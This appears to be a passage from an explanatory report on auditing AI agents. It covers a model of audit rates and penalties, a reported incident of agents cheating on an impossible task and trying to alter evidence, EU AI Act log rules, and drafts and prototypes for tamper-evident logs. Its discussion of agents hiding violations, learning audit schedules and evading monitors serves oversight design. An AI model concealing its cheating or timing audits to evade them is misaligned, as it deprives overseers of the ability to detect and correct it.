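In this example with invented figures, *g* is 10 and *S* is 50. An audit finds an open violation 90 per cent of the time and a hidden one 20 per cent of the time. Hiding a violation reduces its payoff by 4. Following the rules has a payoff of 0.

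| Audit rate | Value of an open violation | Value of a hidden violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.5 | 5 | Violate openly | 9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1 | 4 | Violate and hide it | 4 per cent |
| Just over 60 per cent | Below 0 | Just below 0 | Follow the rules | None |

Doubling the audits from 10 to 20 per cent prevents nothing here and cuts the number of violations found by more than half. A developer who looked only at that number would conclude that the agent was behaving better. In a group of agents that gain different amounts from violations, the extra audits would deter some, but those that continued would have more reason to hide their violations. Gans and Holden also find that the harm these agents cause to others can rise.

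Rare audits can still work if evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be raised. In the example, raising the penalty from 50 to 500 lowers the necessary audit rate from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. A developer can set such a penalty in the goals it trains an agent to pursue, whereas a fine on a person is limited by what the person owns.

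No penalty deters an agent that can destroy all the evidence and still gain from the violation. With *d* = 0 and *c* = 4, the violation is worth 6 whatever the penalty. The developer then has to make concealment harder or the violation less attractive. For example, an agent that earned 7 for reporting that a task was impossible would do better to stop and report it than to commit the violation.

Severe penalties give an agent more reason to find out when audits will happen. That incentive is strongest when audits are rare and penalties severe, the combination that looks cheapest to run. In the model, if the agent can learn the schedule with some effort, audits must meet a minimum rate that doesn't fall however large the penalty becomes.

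According to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation in the July incident survived the agents' known attempts to alter it, but the penalty and the timing failed. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for the task, and stopping earned them nothing, so cheating on an impossible task could not leave them worse off. OpenAI had also fixed the scoring method in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

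Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the paper makes a prediction and doesn't measure how real agents respond. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which an agent learns by trial and error and does better by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly once detection is likely enough. It also suggests a test in which the developer runs a second monitor on the same sample of the agent's work as the first, but never penalizes the agent for what the second monitor finds. If most of the cases flagged by only one monitor were flagged by the second, the agent may have learned to hide from the first.

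Some evidence from simulation suggests that records alone don't deter crime. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which signing every action made no meaningful difference when nothing acted on the signatures. In a later experiment, where agents could report crimes from anywhere, crime was lower in four of five paired runs when a record could prove it than when proof depended on witnesses. However, the agents' instructions also differed between the two conditions.

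The same incentives apply to the lender. If a regulator starts sampling refusals and penalises those with no human review on file, some lenders will begin reviewing loans, and others may have software write the entries. In both cases, fewer refusals will lack a review on file. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to compare the entries with evidence that the lender can't easily alter, such as a document service's own record of whether anyone opened the applicants' files.

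## What do current rules and proposals for AI logs guarantee?

A regulator can sample the lender's refusals only if the lender kept a log. From December 2027, EU law will require many operators of AI systems to keep logs, but it has no rules on signing log entries, proving their dates or protecting them from the operator. Engineers have proposed formats and built prototypes that provide some of these safeguards.

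### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender's system would therefore count as high-risk if the lender used it in the EU.

The current text of *Article 12*, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help identify risks and major unplanned changes, and events that a system's maker and users need to monitor it.

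Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to store the automatically generated logs they control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. activeMind.legal's copy of Article 19 and the European Commission's *Article 26* both give this minimum.

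Six months from 3 March is 3 September. If these duties had applied and nothing required a longer period, the lender could have lawfully deleted its March log a week before an audit on 10 September. Financial institutions under EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, and may therefore have to keep them longer.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention digital signatures, outside timestamps or protection against alteration. Going by their wording, a text file that any administrator can edit might satisfy them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change how the systems work, but an operator that edits its own log is not an outsider.

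Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. According to a guide from aai-institute, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. The lender could therefore decide whether its log names the reviewer.

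The Act may not cover Osei's review, because the duty to keep logs applies to those that the AI system generates automatically, and the lender might record reviews in other software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, times and errors does not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share the work. According to the paper, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or failures of human oversight. Such failures are a good reason to log reviews, but the paper's reading of Article 12 is generous, since the article mentions human checkers only for biometric systems.

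### The postponed dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. The lender had no duty under them in March 2026.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a private company's system is already in use on the starting date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, so the lender could run its present system for years without coming under Article 12. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

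Technical proposals sometimes get these rules wrong. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, although the draft appeared almost four weeks after the EU published the postponement. It also cites Article 12(2) for a duty to follow recognised standards, which that paragraph does not contain, and presents the list for biometric systems as if it covered every high-risk system. That list requires logs to include the input data that led to a match, but Sharif's format allows only a hash of the input, so the operator would have to store the data elsewhere.

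### Unfinished standards

The EU said the postponement was partly due to delays in preparing technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could add the protection against alteration that Article 12 leaves out. The Commission must also issue guidelines on several parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 26.

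The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) cited it in August as a final draft. The standard specifies what kinds of information AI logs should contain but, according to Sahu, lacks a common record format with built-in protection against changes. Sharif describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but ISO/IEC 5338 is the standard on that subject.

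### Stricter rules for drug makers and brokers

Some industries have had stricter rules for decades. Since 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration's "Part 11" rules have required drug makers' computer systems to log when staff create, change or delete an electronic record. A change must not hide the earlier version, so someone who changed "refused automatically" to "reviewed by J. Osei" would have to leave the old words readable. A signed record must also show the signer's name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

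The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that logs every change and deletion so that the original can be recreated. The firms must keep many records for at least three years and some for six.

Both sets of rules give an auditor much more than the AI Act does, but neither requires a timestamp from an outside authority or a copy of the log's latest hash kept outside the firm. If a firm's management controls the software, the administrators' accounts and the clock, it can still break the rules without leaving a trace, so regulators also rely on inspections and penalties.

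### Three drafts for signed action records

In August 2026, Sahu published an Internet-Draft for signed action records, and Sharif and Farley each revised an earlier one. All three are individual proposals, and none is a standard. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft states the author's intention, not a decision by the IETF. The drafts expire in February and March 2027 unless their authors update them.

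| | Farley | Sharif | Sahu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key? | Usually a gateway that decides whether the agent may act | The agent or a separate recorder, if the records have signatures at all | The software that controls the agent's actions, not the agent |
| How does an auditor check the key's authority? | By getting the key from a source outside the record | With the agent's public key; a separate proposal covers the agent's identity | By comparing the key in the record with one from outside the log |
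| Who supplies the time? | The signer | The recorder; a token from a timestamp authority is optional | The signer |
| What exposes a missing entry? | An optional hash chain, except at the end of the log | A hash chain and, ideally, a closing record with a count | A hash chain, except at the end of the log |
| Could an operator regenerate the whole log? | Yes, unless an outsider holds an earlier hash | Yes, unless an outsider holds a token, hash or copy | Yes, unless an outsider holds an earlier hash |

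The second row is about whose key it is. None of the drafts has a way to show that Osei's key was allowed to sign loan reviews on 3 March, so the auditor would still need the lender's table of roles. Farley's draft comes closest. It recommends publishing each key with its start and end dates, and a record can include a hash of the policy files that the gateway applied. If the lender publishes those files, the auditor can recompute the hash and see which rules were in force.

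Farley's hash chain is optional. The first entry in a chain has no link to an earlier entry, and neither does an entry outside any chain, so the format doesn't distinguish the two. A lender could hand over 50 unchained records, withhold ten others, and leave no visible gap.

Even with a chain, an operator can easily remove the newest entries, which Farley points out are usually the ones it would most like to hide. The remedy is a signed statement of the log's entry count and last hash, stored where the operator can't change it. An operator that keeps the statement beside the log can delete both. Farley forbids checking software from calling a log complete without such a statement.

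Farley describes sending records to Rekor, a public transparency log run by the Sigstore project, partly to prevent backdating. This too is optional, and the draft reports only a working proof of concept.

#### Records written before the action

Sharif's most useful addition is a field that shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, the software must log its decision before an agent sends a message, changes a database or moves money, then add a second record with the result. It must also log every refusal of permission before the action could have run. A record written only afterwards doesn't show that anything checked the action first.

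But software that writes an entry in September can still set this field to "before execution" and date the entry 3 March. Sharif forbids backdating, but the standard check tests only that timestamps never go backwards within a session, so a regenerated log would pass. An outside timestamp token would expose the false date.

The format also makes honest late entries awkward. It requires the time an event happened, but not the time someone wrote the record. If the credit officer recorded a 3 March review on 10 March, the entry would break the time-order rule unless it went into a new session.

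Sharif lets an operator replace an entry with a "tombstone" to respect people's legal right to have data erased. This marker keeps the entry's number and hash, so the rest of the chain still verifies. The auditor can see that an entry was removed and what reason the operator gave, but can't read the original entry. If the lender replaced the 14:05 entry, in which a manager overruled Osei, the auditor should ask to see the customer's request for erasure.

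Sharif recommends that a gateway or other separate component write the records. If the lender runs the gateway, this guards against the agent but not against the lender's management. Another recommendation gives better protection by having someone other than the agent's operator keep a second, append-only copy of the log, which is regularly compared with the first.

#### Signatures that may need replacing

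The drafts also use different signature algorithms, and this difference matters more since the unpublished discoveries of late 2026. Sharif's draft uses P-256 for its optional signatures, and Sahu's uses Ed25519. Both algorithms belong to the family that Valsorda suspects is affected, though Sahu's draft allows a second signature with another algorithm. Farley's draft requires software to support Ed25519 but recommends ML-DSA for new systems, so a lender that adopted its format could switch to ML-DSA without changing the rest of its records.

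### Why Sahu's format needs no outside service

Sahu deliberately does not require outside logs or timestamp authorities, so an auditor needs only the records and a trusted copy of the signer's public key. One reason for this choice is that some machines in regulated or isolated settings have no connection to an outside service. Sahu also argues that an auditor in a dispute can't assume such a service is honest.

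Sahu links the entries with the same aim. In the other two drafts, the software converts the previous record to a canonical form before hashing it. Sahu hashes the previous line of the file exactly as it stands, including its signature and any fields that the checker doesn't recognise, so differences in number formatting can't lead two programs to compute different hashes.

But this means harmless changes can break the chain. Suppose the lender's database exports an entry with its fields in a different order. The signature still passes, because the checker rebuilds the signed text from the fields, but the link from the next entry fails. The auditor would get the same two results if someone with the key had edited the entry and signed it again, so the auditor should ask for the original file before suspecting anyone.

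Sahu acknowledges that the design's dates come from the signer's own clock, that someone could delete the newest entries without breaking the chain, and that anyone with the key can invent a log or re-sign an edited one.

That last weakness limits Sahu's claim that the format can support the statement "this log has not been altered since it was written". The format can support that statement if anyone who might alter the log has the records but not the key, but the lender has both.

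An auditor can check a log offline and still use outside evidence. Sahu is right that an isolated machine can't wait for a timestamp authority before every action, but once the operator has obtained a timestamp token or a registration receipt, an auditor can check it without a network connection. Even an isolated site could have an employee take the log's latest 32-byte hash to a regulator every Friday. A dishonest outside service doesn't weaken the signatures, since an auditor who distrusts it can ignore its evidence. Sahu allows all of this and plans a signed statement of the log's length and last hash for a later version. Until an operator adds something of this kind, an auditor who suspects the operator gains little from the format beyond a signature that the operator can't easily disown.

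### When is an entry safely stored?

A log can also lose entries in a crash. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before copying it to disk, and a power cut erases whatever is still in memory. The program can instead have the data copied to disk immediately and wait for the copy to finish, which engineers call synchronisation.

Suppose the lender's gateway doesn't wait:

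1. At 14:02:00.000 it writes an entry for a refusal letter and tells the agent that the entry is in the log.
2. At 14:02:00.010 the agent sends the letter.
3. At 14:02:00.015 the power fails, with the entry still in memory.

If a crash loses the newest log entry, the first entry written after the restart links to the one before the lost entry, so the hash chain has no gap. To an auditor, the log looks the same as if someone had deliberately deleted the newest entry, so a lender that did delete one could blame a crash.

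If the gateway had waited for the entry to be saved to disk before replying, the agent could not have sent the letter without a matching entry. A crash could still leave an entry for a letter that was never sent, which is one reason for Sharif's second record after the action.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, that checks each request against a policy, adds an entry to its log and returns a signed confirmation stating whether the entry had reached the disk. A customer or business partner who keeps a confirmation marked "durable" can later demand the matching entry, and the operator will find it hard to claim that a power failure prevented it from being saved. If a write fails, the system stops instead of continuing with a gap in the log. After a restart, it discards an incomplete final entry but rejects a log with a missing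 entry number or a damaged complete entry.

Beshane measured the cost on one Apple M4 Pro computer. The test used a single text-matching policy, three lengths of prompt and one, four or eight threads (requests in progress at the same time). Each combination ran 20 times with 1,000 measured requests. These are the results for four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| What the system does before replying | Median delay | Requests per second |
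|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy only | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Also signs and writes the entry, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Also waits until the entry's data are on the disk | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Also waits for the file's other details, such as the time of its last change | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower, and extra threads didn't help because the system stores one entry at a time to keep them in order. It stores about 243 entries a second, so each takes about 4.1 milliseconds. With four requests taking turns, each waits about 16 milliseconds, and with eight the median wait was 32 milliseconds.

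This hardly matters for the lender. On a day with 2,310 requests, the disk would be busy for less than ten seconds in total, and 16 milliseconds is too short to notice in a loan decision. An operator with thousands of actions a second would have to store several entries in one disk operation and confirm them together, a method Beshane did not test.

The system can also group entries in a Merkle tree and sign its root. Doing this for 100,000 entries took 97 milliseconds, and reloading and checking a log of that size after a restart took just under a second.

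The tests covered damaged files and incomplete entries, but Beshane doesn't report testing a power cut. The guarantee also depends on the disk, since some hardware reports data as stored before it is. The measurements leave out network delays, AI models and more complex policies. Because the prototype has no outside witness, an operator could still restore an older valid copy of the log or show different versions to different people. The prototype also doesn't check the times or user names it receives from other software. Beshane acknowledges these limits and also found that the released code for the first RuntimeGuard-AI didn't reproduce the speeds in its paper.

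### The cost of publishing log heads

Waiting until an entry is written to disk protects it from a crash, but the operator can still edit the disk. The Agent Flight Recorder, whose tests against forged logs were reported by Bindschaedler and colleagues, addresses this by publishing log heads on a blockchain. Each entry records the action the agent proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also identifies the documents the agent read, the versions of its software and any other agent that delegated the task. The log holds only hashes of the full details. The recorder can encrypt the details themselves under a different key for each entry, so an auditor can read, for example, three entries out of a thousand without access to the rest.

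For the main workload, a program generated up to 10,000 synthetic actions of eight kinds, such as shell commands, database queries and approvals, and the researchers repeated the speed test 30 times. The median of 48 microseconds is the total time to record an entry. Ordinary logging in JSON took 20 microseconds, so the protection added about 28. The slowest 1 per cent of entries took around 30 milliseconds or more, because every hundredth entry closed a batch and made the program sign a blockchain transaction. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for the ordinary log.

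The median also suggests that the recorder doesn't wait for the disk to save each entry. Beshane's prototype, which does wait, needed about 4 milliseconds per entry on similar hardware, more than 80 times as long. A power cut could therefore probably erase the Flight Recorder's latest entries, although the researchers didn't test this.

The estimate of $2.30 for publishing the 1,000 heads that cover 100,000 entries rests on 100 transactions on a test network and on assumed prices. A head used about 91,800 units of "gas", the measure of work on such networks. At 10⁻¹¹ of a unit of the currency ether per unit of gas, and $2,500 per ether, one head costs

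91,800 × 10⁻¹¹ × $2,500 ≈ $0.0023

Both prices change constantly, so the real cost could be several times higher or lower.

Separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the right field returned only that entry. The researchers invented both the attack and the questions, so an investigator with a real incident and a good search tool might see a smaller difference.

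Apart from the synthetic workload, they tested the recorder's speed on only 38 actions from five real runs of a coding agent. They didn't compare the blockchain with a timestamp authority or a transparency log in practice, or measure how long a published head takes to reach the network. They state that the recorder isn't designed to guarantee completeness, and they leave to future work a gateway whose hardware could attest that it is running the recorder unaltered. If the lender's agent could reach the mail server without going through the recorder, a letter sent that way would leave no entry, however often the recorder published a head.
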